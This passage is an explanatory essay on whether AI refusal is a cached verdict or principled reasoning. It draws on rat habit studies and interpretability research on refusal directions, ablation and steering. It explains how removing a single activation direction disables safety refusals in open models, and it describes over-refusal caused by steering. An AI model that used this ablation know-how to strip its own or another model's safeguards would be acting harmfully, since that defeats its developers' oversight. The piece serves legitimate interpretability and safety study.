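# Is AI refusal a cached verdict or principled reasoning? The mechanistic evidence

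## What is a cached verdict, and how could one be told from reasoning?

A language model refuses when it declines a request, usually because an answer could help someone do harm. Companies train chat models to refuse requests about weapons, malware, fraud and many other topics, and researchers have looked inside the models to learn how refusal works. They found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls much of refusal, that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, and that a little further training removes refusal. Many readers conclude that the models store verdicts, pairing kinds of request with the answer "no", and do not reason from any principle about harm. Whether that follows depends on what it means to store a verdict, a question psychologists studied in rats long before chat models existed.

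Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's front door without the key, and two models refuse in the same words. The sorting model has matched the request to a familiar type, break-ins, which has a refusal attached. The weighing model has worked out that the owner has not agreed, that the user may well want to steal, and that instructions would help. Nobody could tell the two apart from the transcripts. Now the user adds that the neighbour is lying unconscious in the hallway, visible through the letterbox, and that the ambulance is twenty minutes away. If the story is believable, the weighing model's reasons for refusing no longer apply, so its answer should change. The sorting model would still refuse, because the request still matches the break-in type.

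The sorting model's refusal is a *cached verdict*, a stored response to a type of request, produced without working through the reasons at the time. The weighing model does *principled reasoning*, which means it decides from reasons or rules, and its decision changes when they change.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Inside the model, each token position has a long list of numbers, a vector, which passes through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds the result back in:

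stream after layer *n* = stream before layer *n* + what layer *n* computes

This running vector is the *residual stream*. Whatever an early layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a vector, we can measure how far it lies along a given *direction* and compare the results for different requests.

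A model trained only to predict ordinary text does not reliably refuse anything. Developers add refusal in two ways, usually one after the other. In imitation, they collect example conversations, including harmful requests followed by refusals, and adjust the model to make each token of the example answers more probable. In preference training, the model produces several answers to one request, people or another model pick the one they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. Developers often fit a separate reward model to those choices and use its scores as the reward. Any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset is called *fine-tuning*.

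Imitation training gives a model answers to match, and preference training gives it judgements on answers, but neither has to include the reasons behind them. A model could therefore learn which answer goes with which kind of request without learning the reasons, which is *verdict-level learning*. Neither method guarantees this outcome. The model may instead learn a general rule, because it has already processed an enormous amount of text about burglary, consent and injury before refusal training, and one rule about harm may fit ten thousand example refusals more compactly than ten thousand separate entries. Some developers also include the reasons in training. For example, in deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains a model to recall a written safety policy and reason over it.

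An ordinary chat model starts its answer immediately, so whatever determines whether the first token is "Sorry" or "Sure" has to happen while the model processes the prompt. A *reasoning model* first writes a *chain of thought*, text that is fed back in as input, so the final answer can draw on intermediate conclusions that would take too many steps to reach in one pass. A model without a chain of thought may still reason, because several dozen layers can do a lot of computing, some of which might amount to weighing considerations. A chain of thought can also just justify a refusal that was already fixed before the model wrote it.

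### Where the word "cached" comes from

In computing, a cache stores a result so that it doesn't have to be computed again. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, used the word for one of two ways an animal might choose. They worked within reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can learn from reward which actions to take.

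Their example is a hungry rat in a box with a lever and a food tray. Pressing the lever drops a pellet into the tray, and going to the tray then gets the rat its food. Going to the tray first gets it nothing. A *model-based* agent stores how the box works: which action leads to which situation, and what the food at the end is worth. It computes the value of pressing when it needs it, by following the branches forward. The value *Q* of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

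Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

where T is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, the sum runs over all the situations that might follow, and the maximum is over the actions available there. At the end of a branch the value is simply the reward. A *model-free* agent keeps only the finished numbers. Next to "press, at the start" it has a 1, next to "go to the tray, at the start" it has a 0, and nothing in the store mentions pellets.

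A model-free agent learns these stored values by correcting them against the rewards it receives. In an example from Cushman (2013), *Action, Outcome, and Value*, an action with a stored value of 1.3 brings a reward of 2.0, and the agent raises its estimate part of the way, to 1.5. An action that merely leads to another valuable action also gains some of that value, so over many trials the food's value spreads back to pressing the lever. Choosing takes little computation because the agent only compares a few stored numbers, but those numbers do not change when the food loses its value. A model-based agent that learns the pellets are poisonous will compute a new value for pressing the next time it chooses, whereas a model-free agent has to press the lever, eat the pellets and correct its estimate, perhaps many times.

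Caching can be useful. According to Daw and colleagues, the brain runs both systems and follows whichever estimates the value with less uncertainty. Forward search makes better use of scarce experience, so the brain follows it early on. After long practice on a simple task, the brain may follow the cache instead, because recalling a value avoids the errors that build up in a long calculation. By the same logic, a stored refusal might be a sensible design for a request that comes up constantly and always deserves the same answer.

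Engineers would classify most of the reinforcement learning they apply to chat models as model-free, but that term describes the training procedure, not what the trained network computes when a request arrives. A network could learn to look ahead at consequences through purely model-free training.

### The devaluation test

The standard way to tell the two kinds of control apart from outside is *outcome devaluation*. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) explains it through an experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after eating one of the two kinds, until the rats would no longer touch it. This was the kind they had pressed for in some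 rats and the other kind in the rest. The experimenters then put the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivered any pellets.

The test works because the lever no longer delivers food. If pellets had kept coming, even a rat pressing out of habit would have learned that the lever now brought something nasty, and pressed less. Without pellets, a rat can only press less by combining two things it has already learned: that the lever produces this food, and that this food is now disgusting. The rats whose earned pellets had become disgusting did press less than the rats whose free pellets had, so they were acting on the consequences of pressing. An animal that keeps pressing after the food has lost its value is acting from habit.

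*Stimulus control of habits* (2023) describes a clear example of a habit. Rats learned to press one of two levers for sugar pellets, depending on a signal. The experimenters then gave some of the rats an aversion to the pellets. When no food came, these rats pressed as much as the others and still favoured the correct lever for each signal. They pressed less than the others only once pellets started arriving again. So a habit can discriminate well between situations even when it doesn't depend on whether the outcome is still wanted, and a chat model that refuses all the right requests may not be reasoning. Because the habit also changed with fresh feedback, a change in refusals after retraining isn't evidence of reasoning either. Better evidence would be a refusal that changes when the model is given new information without retraining.

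Whether an animal responds to devaluation depends greatly on how it was trained. Daw and colleagues review results in which moderately trained rats respond, but heavily trained rats do so only when the task offers two actions for two different foods. Perez and Dickinson report that the reward schedule also matters. Rats stayed sensitive when every press had a fixed chance of producing food, but not when food became available only with the passage of time, even when the experimenters matched the chance of reward per press. The same act can therefore rest on knowledge of consequences in one animal and on habit in another. I expect at least as much variety among chat models, which differ in their training far more than laboratory rats do.

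People have turned out to be harder to test. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to use extra practice to make people's responses insensitive to devaluation. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) note that the one earlier success did not replicate in two larger studies. They suspect that the usual tests are so conspicuous, and the training so short, that people think about what they are doing. The same worry applies to chat models, because a prompt stating that the reason for refusing no longer holds may lead the model to weigh reasons when it wouldn't in an everyday refusal. Passing such a test would show that a model can respond to reasons, but not that its ordinary refusals rest on them.

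Psychologists also disagree about what a habit stores. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) compares the classic view, in which a habit links a cue directly to a response, with the model-free view, in which the cue calls up a stored value. Nebe and colleagues found that people formed stronger habits for choices they had made more often in training, and that this kind of habit had little to do with value-based measures. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) also found evidence for learning by repetition alone. Refusal training is loosely parallel, since imitation works by repetition and preference training by something like reward. Either could produce a cached verdict. But a larger competing value, such as that of being helpful, might override a verdict stored as a value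 and not one stored as a bare link, which has no value to outweigh.

### Cached values in moral judgement

Cushman applied the distinction to morality. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but few would push a man in front of it to save the five. In his account, a forward-looking system favours saving the five in both cases, but pushing someone also carries a negative value, stored from past pushes that ended in tears or punishment, while flipping a switch does not. He cites an experiment in which people pretended to commit violent acts, such as firing a replica gun at the experimenter. Although they knew that nobody would be hurt, their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same thing.

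Stored values of this kind can depend on context, so that swinging a hammer at a shin has a bad value and swinging it at a nail has a good one. A value can even attach to a step in a plan as abstract as "harm a person", which is how Cushman explains why people judge harm used as a means more severely than harm as a side-effect. A model could therefore have a fully general internal category of harm and still use it only to look up "refuse".

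The moral application is contested. Ayars (2016) points out that people learn aversions to many actions they do not think wrong, so moral judgement must involve something more. Ayars adds that there is little evidence for a central prediction of the account, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will judge differently.

### Three questions in one phrase

Calling a refusal a cached verdict answers three questions at once: how the model produces the refusal when it responds, what training taught it, and whether the refusal changes when the reasons for it change. A refusal can be cached in one of these senses and not in another. A driver brakes at a red light by reflex, but she has learned what the light is for and will drive through it when a police officer waves her on. An official may write three pages of reasons for rejecting an application that he would have rejected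 whatever it said.

Learning is also a separate question from the other two. A model trained only on verdicts may have worked out the principle behind them, as a student can infer a rule of grammar from corrected sentences, while a model trained on reasons may have learned just to recite them after refusing. The devaluation test measures updating directly and bears on the other two questions only by inference. Evidence about where refusal sits in a network helps show how the refusal comes about, but inferring what the model learned would take a further argument.

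### A principle that has become fast

A defender of the models can accept that refusal is quick and automatic but still argue that it is principled. An experienced pharmacist turns away a forged prescription at a glance, without first going over the dangers of opioids. Her judgment still rests on reasons she has learned over years, and she would act differently if those reasons were different. Perhaps training turns a principle about harm into a fast response, much as programmers *compile* a program by translating it once into a form that runs fast and serves the same purpose.

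Cognitive scientists study a related idea called *amortised inference*, which means doing a calculation once and reusing the result in later ones. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, showed 146 people a chain of command whose officers might take bribes. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if his superior had, and 0.3 if the superior had stayed loyal. People answered two questions, and the calculation for the harder one included the calculation for the easier one. When the easier question came first, people's answers to it predicted their answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). When the harder question came first, the correlation disappeared. In a second experiment, people answered the harder question faster when they had an earlier result to reuse.

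Reuse can therefore be detected, because an error in the stored piece appears in every answer built on it. If a chat model wrongly treats a harmless chemical as dangerous, a compiled principle should spread that mistake to all the requests that depend on the judgement. There is no reason to expect this pattern if the model is using a memorised list.

Research on skill offers a sharper test, which is whether practice on some problems helps with new ones. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) contrasts two ways a skill can become automatic. Children first add by counting and later just remember that 6 and 7 make 13. Those remembered answers should help little with sums they have not practised. If practice had instead made them count faster, they would improve as much on new sums as on old ones. Rickard (1997) disputes other parts of Logan's theory but found the same pattern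 with invented arithmetic. People had switched entirely to memory by about the sixtieth encounter with each problem, and what they learned was highly specific to the problems they had practised.

Cached values can be stored in a look-up table or in a *function approximator*, a formula fitted to past cases that also returns values for new ones (Kool et al., 2018). A neural network is a function approximator, so its cached refusals will extend to new wordings that resemble old ones. Rephrasing the question about the neighbour's door therefore proves very little. A better test is a request that has the same grounds for refusal but doesn't resemble the original, such as a user asking for help with a message that will convince a locksmith he lives at the neighbour's address. Another is a request that resembles the original but gives no grounds for refusal, such as a user asking how burglars get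 through front doors because he is choosing a lock for his own. Refusing this last request would be *over-refusal*, which means declining a harmless request, often because it looks like a harmful one.

Changing the grounds for a refusal further separates the accounts, but changes to facts and changes to rules have different effects. A compiled principle still takes facts as inputs, so learning that the neighbour is unconscious should affect its output. The rule itself is fixed in the network's weights. If the operator of a locksmiths' training service tells the model that questions about opening doors are now allowed, a compiled rule can't take that change into account, whereas a model that reasons from the rules it is given can use the new one immediately.

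### What each account predicts

| | Memorised list | Compiled principle | Reasoning at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A compact link from type of request to refusal | Also compact, but driven by features that track the grounds | Separate considerations, combined before the refusal |
| Timing | Settled by the time the request ends | Settled by the time the request ends | Open until the weighing is done, which may be well into a chain of thought |
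| Removability | Easy to remove, with no principle left behind | The fast response can go while knowledge of the harm stays | Hard to remove without disturbing the reasons or their link to the answer |
| Changed facts | No change while the request still looks like its type | Change, if the principle takes that fact as an input | Change |
| Changed rules | No change without retraining | No change without retraining | Change |

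The top three rows are weaker evidence than they look. A memorised list and a compiled principle predict nearly the same location and timing, so a compact, early refusal does not show which one produced it. Removability is weak evidence because even the most careful weighing of reasons has to end in a step that produces "yes" or "no", and an experimenter who disables that step will remove the refusal without affecting the reasons.

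The rows on changed facts and rules do better, but users can lie about what has changed. If a model helps everyone who says they need to open a door to reach an unconscious neighbour, it will also help burglars who make up that story. A model that still refuses after hearing new information may have a cached verdict, or it may have weighed the story and found it unlikely. A fair test has to change the grounds for refusal in a way that the model has good reason to believe.

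## What does the single refusal direction show?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, switched off refusal in 13 chat models by erasing one direction from each model's residual stream. Adding the same direction while a model read a harmless request usually made it refuse that too. If a single number determines whether a model refuses, reasons seem to play little part in the decision. The result is therefore a natural starting point for anyone who thinks refusals are cached verdicts.

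The team first looked for the particular components that produce refusal, but they found only a rough outline and learned little from it, as they explain in an earlier post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They then tried the simpler hypothesis that many different harmful requests produce one intermediate signal, and that the model writes a refusal once that signal is in the residual stream. If so, erasing the signal should stop the model refusing harmful requests, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

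### Finding the direction

All 13 models were *open*, meaning anyone can download their weights. They had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from Alibaba (Qwen), 01.AI (Yi), Google (Gemma) and Meta (Llama-2 and Llama-3). By the team's classification, Qwen and Yi learned to refuse by imitation, and Gemma and Llama learned through preference training.

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for phishing ideas, and 128 harmless ones, such as a request for a Memorial Day speech. They recorded the residual stream at the few tokens after the instruction. Chat software adds these same tokens to every message to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches them, so any difference in the stream there comes from what the user asked.

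For each layer and each of these tokens, the team took the *difference in means*:

r = mean stream over harmful instructions − mean stream over harmless instructions

Averaging removes most of what is specific to one request. Requests about phishing and trespassing change the residual stream in different ways, which tend to cancel over 128 instructions, while anything the harmful instructions share stays in the average. Subtracting the average for harmless instructions then removes what both sets share, such as being an instruction in English.

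This produces many candidates. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five tokens after the instruction, which makes 160. To choose one, the team tested each candidate on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions. They removed the candidate and measured how likely the model still was to open with a token typical of its refusals, which for Llama-3 is the "I" of "I cannot". The candidate that lowered this most won, if it met three conditions:

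- Adding it had to push refusal of harmless instructions above even odds on average.
- Removing it had to leave the model's behaviour on harmless instructions nearly unchanged. The team measured this by *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and set the limit at 0.1.
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers. Close to the output, directions correspond to particular words, and a model that can't produce "I" can't say "I cannot", whatever it has decided.

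In Llama-3 8B, the selected direction came from layer 12 of 32. In most of the other models, it also came from near the middle.

### Removing it and adding it

Removing a direction, or *directional ablation*, means subtracting whatever part of the stream x lies along it. If r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, then

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Suppose the stream had only two numbers. Harmful instructions average (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1), so the difference is r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, which makes r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful request puts the stream at (7, 1). Its component along r̂ is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) leaves (4, −3), whose component along r̂ is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.

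A harmless request at (2, 1) has a component of 2, and the same operation moves it to (0.8, −0.6), where its component is also 0. A layer that reads only along r̂ now gets the same value for both requests. The requests still differ along the axis perpendicular to r̂, where the harmful one is five times as far from zero as the harmless one. Real streams have a thousand or more axes, so removing one direction leaves nearly all the other information about a request intact.

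*Activation addition* does the opposite: x′ = x + r. It moves the harmless request from (2, 1) to (5, 5) and raises its component along r from 2 to 7. Activation addition is a form of *steering*, which means adding or subtracting a chosen direction to see how behaviour changes.

For the first test, Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and every token position, so that later layers could not add it back. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of harm. Refusals fell sharply across the models. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier labeled safe fell from 97% to 15%.

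In the second test, they gave the models 100 harmless instructions and added the direction only at the layer it came from. The models now refused many of the instructions. Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can strain the body. It also refused to list verbs in the present continuous, describing this as illegal and unethical.

Removing the direction did little other damage. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, compared with 79.9 before. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, where every model's score fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points. This may be because many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics models refuse to discuss. The models could also still produce the wording of a refusal. For example, Llama-3 8B could write out a stock refusal sentence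 when a user asked for one.

The team also asked the altered Llama-3 8B which of five requests it should refuse. It picked the same three as the unaltered model, including a request for petrol bomb instructions, but its reasons were muddled. Its reason for refusing the petrol bomb request was that the question was factual and not creative. In this one example, the model could still identify which requests to refuse after it had lost the tendency to refuse them.

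The signal also seems to exist before refusal training. In four *base models*, which have not yet had that training, harmful instructions produced activity along the chat version's refusal direction, and harmless ones produced much less. Refusal training apparently linked refusing to this existing signal. This is evidence against the idea that models refuse by checking a list of memorised requests, but they could still be applying a cached verdict to a general category of harm.

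### What the tests mix together

The difference in means used to find the direction cannot separate whether an instruction is harmful from whether the model is about to refuse, because chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful instructions and answer nearly all of the harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might stand for harm or danger, or for nothing that has a simple name. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when a small Qwen model declined because it didn't know the answer, the difference in means also picked up the topic of the question and how current it was.

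Refusals are also hard to score. The team counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one altered model explained that it is round, and this counted as compliance. Another said it could not help but then did, and this counted as a refusal. The safety classifier catches many such cases, but the step that selected the direction relied entirely on opening tokens, so it favoured whichever direction had the most influence on how an answer begins.

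Even after the team removed the refusal direction, Llama-2 gave far fewer harmful answers when it had its default *system prompt*. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation, and Llama-2's default tells the model not to produce harmful, unethical or illegal content. The team tested the altered models on 159 harmful requests from another test set. Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of them without the system prompt and 22.6% with it. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%.

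Qwen's default prompt says nothing about safety, and replacing it with Llama-2's barely helped. The rate for Qwen 7B fell from 79.2% to 75.5%. The team could not explain why the two families differed. In Llama-2, at least, a written rule could restore much of the caution the model lost when the direction was removed.

### One direction or many?

The original experiment looked for the best single direction, so it could not show that there was only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched more widely in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They started from a random direction, rather than an average, and adjusted it step by step until it met three conditions. Removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests, adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it had to leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

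They then searched for whole regions of such directions, in the shape of a *cone*. A cone contains every direction you can make by mixing a few basis directions without using negative amounts, which would push towards compliance. In all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal. The weakest directions in a cone got weaker as the number of dimensions rose, especially in small models.

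Finding five dimensions does not show that there are five mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues took two directions at right angles and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers, because those layers compute new activity from their input. They therefore set a stricter standard, *representational independence*, which requires that removing one direction not change how strongly the other shows up at any layer. Several directions met this standard, though those found later had less effect than those found earlier. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together disabled refusal more thoroughly than removing the difference in means.

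That is good evidence for more than one route to refusal. However, the team note that their search may have favoured directions similar to the original one, because they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated with the help of the original direction.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared refusals made for different reasons, using 11 sets of requests that models decline or should decline. Some requests involved crime or hate speech, while others were incomplete, asked for something the model couldn't do, or treated the model as a person. One set consisted of harmless questions that sound harmful. The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each set. Typical pairs of these directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same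 direction and 0 means a right angle.

Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. At full strength, each one made Gemma 2 9B refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests. Almost any push towards refusal would look the same at that strength, but the team saw a similar trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests at weaker settings. The directions did change how the model refused. The one from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it wasn't human, and the one from incomplete requests made it say briefly that it was confused.

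Removing directions gave less uniform results. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions unlocked at most 14.1% of the harmful requests the model had refused, while removing a direction averaged over all 11 sets unlocked 81.1%. Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals but left many others in place. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% that removing their main safety direction unlocked in Gemma, so the individual figures deserve some caution. Still, both results suggest that different refusals share a large component but also have components of their own. Mistaken refusals may be especially spread out, since *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that they occupy more dimensions than refusals of harmful requests.

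Such different directions can act alike because they feed into the same later components, at least in the two small models where Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared them. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, they derived refusal directions by three methods and traced which connections inside the model carried their effects. The directions had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. But about a tenth of the connections was enough to reproduce 85% of the effect of steering, and the sets of connections for the three directions overlapped by roughly 90%. The set found for one direction also worked for the others.

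Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, asked whether a model uses the same mechanism to decline when it doesn't know something as when a request is harmful. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests: one unanswerable, one harmful, and a near-copy of each that the model should answer. Matching the wording removes much of the difference in topic that confounds the original comparison. The refusal directions for unanswerable and harmful requests had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model, at the layer where they were most similar.

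Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and later layers fill in whether the grounds are ignorance or harm. If that is right, it favours the cached reading, because the verdict comes before the grounds. But their data make this order less clear. Even at the layer where the directions for the two kinds of refusal agreed most, each had a substantial part that the other lacked. The researchers also trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads information off the activations, to recognise refusals from ignorance. At that same layer, it was only 58% to 63% accurate on refusals of harmful requests, where guessing would give 50%, and this poor transfer began in early layers. So the activations already carry some information about the grounds when the supposed commitment happens.

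### Refusing because of a rule in the prompt

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) counted how many directions it takes to turn refusal on and off reliably. For refusals of harmful requests in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one was enough, and adding more brought little improvement. So Arditi and colleagues' claim holds for the kind of refusal they studied, as long as "single" means that one direction is enough, not that only one exists.

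But when the prompt told the model to refuse everything and the user asked something harmless, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion, even five directions could not reliably control refusal. Removing them had little effect in Llama, and removing several made Qwen's answers incoherent.

The method may explain some of this failure. Wang and colleagues derived these five directions from finished responses by comparing refusals with helpful answers to the same question. Directions found that way may capture how a refusal reads more than what triggers it.

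That objection does not apply to another of their results. They removed the directions that reliably disable refusals of harmful requests while the model was under instructions to refuse everything, and it mostly kept refusing. These models therefore have a way of refusing that depends little on the safety direction and responds to a rule in the prompt. Obeying "refuse everything" takes no thought about harm, so this is far from principled reasoning about it. But it shows that a model can refuse under a new rule without retraining, which neither a memorised list nor a compiled principle would allow. Llama-2's recovery under its system prompt may be another example of this ability, although nobody has shown that the two share a mechanism.

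### Every yes-or-no decision has a bottleneck

This evidence doesn't yet show whether the safety direction carries a cached verdict or the result of weighing. Suppose the sorting model and the weighing model both refuse whenever a certain signal in the stream is above zero. The sorting model sets this signal to a stored number, 3 for break-ins and −1 for recipes. The weighing model sets it to its estimate of harm minus its estimate of benefit. One user asks about the neighbour's door, and another asks for a soup recipe.

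| | Looks up a label | Weighs harm against benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's door | 3, refuses | 5 − 2 = 3, refuses |
| Soup recipe | −1, answers | 0 − 1 = −1, answers |
| Door, direction removed | 0, answers | 0, answers |
| Recipe, direction added | −1 + 4 = 3, refuses | −1 + 4 = 3, refuses |
| Door, neighbour unconscious inside | 3, refuses | 5 − 9 = −4, answers |

The difference in means is 3 − (−1) = 4 for both models, along the same direction. Removing that direction stops both from refusing, and adding it makes both refuse to give a soup recipe. These results are in the third and fourth rows, which correspond to Arditi and colleagues' two tests. The models differ only in the last row, and to fill it in, an experimenter has to change the facts without intervening on the activations.

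In a real model, a bottleneck of this kind is unavoidable at the very end. To score each possible next token, the model compares the final stream x with a vector u for that token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, its preference for "Sorry" over "Sure" is

score(Sorry) − score(Sure) = (u_Sorry − u_Sure) · x

The difference between the logits of two opening words is the component of the last layer's activation along one fixed direction, multiplied by a constant. So a choice between two opening words always depends on a single direction at that layer. For a closely related reason, Arditi and colleagues excluded the final fifth of the layers when they selected a refusal direction.

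The refusal direction is a less trivial finding because it appears well before the output and works for many kinds of harm. Its early appearance could support the view that refusals are cached. By layer 12 of 32, before writing a word, a model has had few steps in which to weigh anything, which is a fair argument against long chains of inference. The most effective direction came from layer 12, but the decision need not be complete there, and the direction might be an input to it.

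Suppose the direction carries the weighing model's estimate of harm rather than its final score. Removing it changes the score from 5 − 2 to 0 − 2, so the model answers. The yoga refusal then has two possible explanations. If the added direction means "refuse", it made Gemma refuse, and Gemma generated reasons to fit. If it means "harmful", it falsely raised Gemma's estimate of harm, and refusing was a sensible response to that estimate. Gemma's mention of strain on the body is consistent with both explanations.

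### What the finding does rule out

Removing one direction from the middle of the network disabled refusal across ten kinds of harm, so the models do not have separate mechanisms for fraud, violence and malware that share nothing until the last few layers. The exam scores show that refusal can also be removed without making the model worse at everything else. These findings hold at least for open models of this generation that answer without a chain of thought. Whether they carry over to reasoning models is a separate question.

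The finding is also evidence against a second safeguard, in which a model keeps considering harm as it writes and might stop partway through an answer. With the direction removed, Llama-3 8B began a fluent newspaper exposé about a president's supposed heroin habit, a request it had previously refused. But the researchers removed the direction at every token, including those of the answer, so they would also have disabled any later check that relied on it. The experiment therefore rules out only a backup that doesn't use this direction and is strong enough to stop the answer on its own. Even that conclusion is doubtful for Llama-2 with its system prompt.

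The altered models may still have recognised the harm and helped anyway, which is the possibility that would count most against the view that these models refuse on principle. Llama-3 8B's list of requests to reject is only weak evidence for this, because it is a single list. Testing it properly requires finding out whether a model's judgement of harm is separate from its signal to refuse.

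## Does a model judge harm separately from deciding to refuse?

A chat model might detect that a request is harmful and then decide separately to refuse it. Or a single signal might represent both harm and refusal, in which case erasing the refusal direction would also erase any judgement of harm the model makes. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the two signals in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models and found them at different points in the prompt.

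### A few tokens apart

The team noticed that models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the formatting tokens after the user's message were missing. The models had still read the whole instruction, so some step towards refusing seemed to happen at the formatting tokens. The team therefore compared the residual stream at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt.

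At each of these tokens, they averaged the stream over harmful instructions that the model refused, and over harmless ones that it answered. Harm and refusal coincide in these averages, as they do in those behind the refusal direction, but the model's mistakes can separate them. When the model answered a harmful request, the stream at the end of the instruction resembled the stream for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, it resembled the stream for other requests the model answered. Harmless questions that the model wrongly refused resembled other harmless ones at first, and refused requests a few tokens later.

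This could still be a single signal if the model revises its estimate of harm between the two tokens and gets it wrong. To rule that out, Zhao and colleagues steered the models with a *harm direction*, the difference between the models' activations on harmful and harmless instructions, measured at the end of the instruction. In Llama-2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not tell from refusals alone what each one does.

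The researchers needed a question where recognising harm and refusing would produce different words. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Without steering, the model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. The researchers concluded that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm.

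That conclusion is less certain than it seems, because "No" is also a word for refusing. In Zhao and colleagues' other example, the user wanted to make a bomb, and adding the refusal direction changed the correct "Certainly" to "No". The direction probably just favours negative words rather than making the model judge bombs to be safe. If so, the "No" about the cake isn't evidence about the model's judgement. A reader raised a similar concern under the team's post, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and one of the researchers agreed that the direction may elicit refusal words directly. The result for the harm direction is stronger, because a push towards refusing would be unlikely to produce "Certainly".

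Even that result has not held in every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of such answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it first seemed to reverse 23%, but it reversed none in a stricter comparison with random directions of the same size.

Researchers also disagree about how distinct the two directions are. *HARC* (2026) reports that they separate only in certain layers, mostly late ones in Llama-3.1-8B. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found them closely aligned wherever it could estimate both, with similarities of 0.76 to 0.97 of the ceiling. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of examples, because comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones mixes harm with refusal. The mistakes that Zhao and colleagues studied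 avoid this problem, so they are the best evidence that the signals differ.

### From particular harms to "harmful"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines where the harm signal comes from by tracing refusals back through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where the team works. The team built a more readable stand-in for part of the network out of 30 million *features*, units that often respond to one recognisable concept. They mapped the steps from a prompt to the first word of the answer by following which features activated which others, then checked the map by suppressing features in the real model.

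When a user asked how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. These and the word "make" activated features for making a bomb, which activated features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those activated a group of features for harmful requests and refusals, which made the model more likely to output "I", the word that usually opens Claude's refusals.

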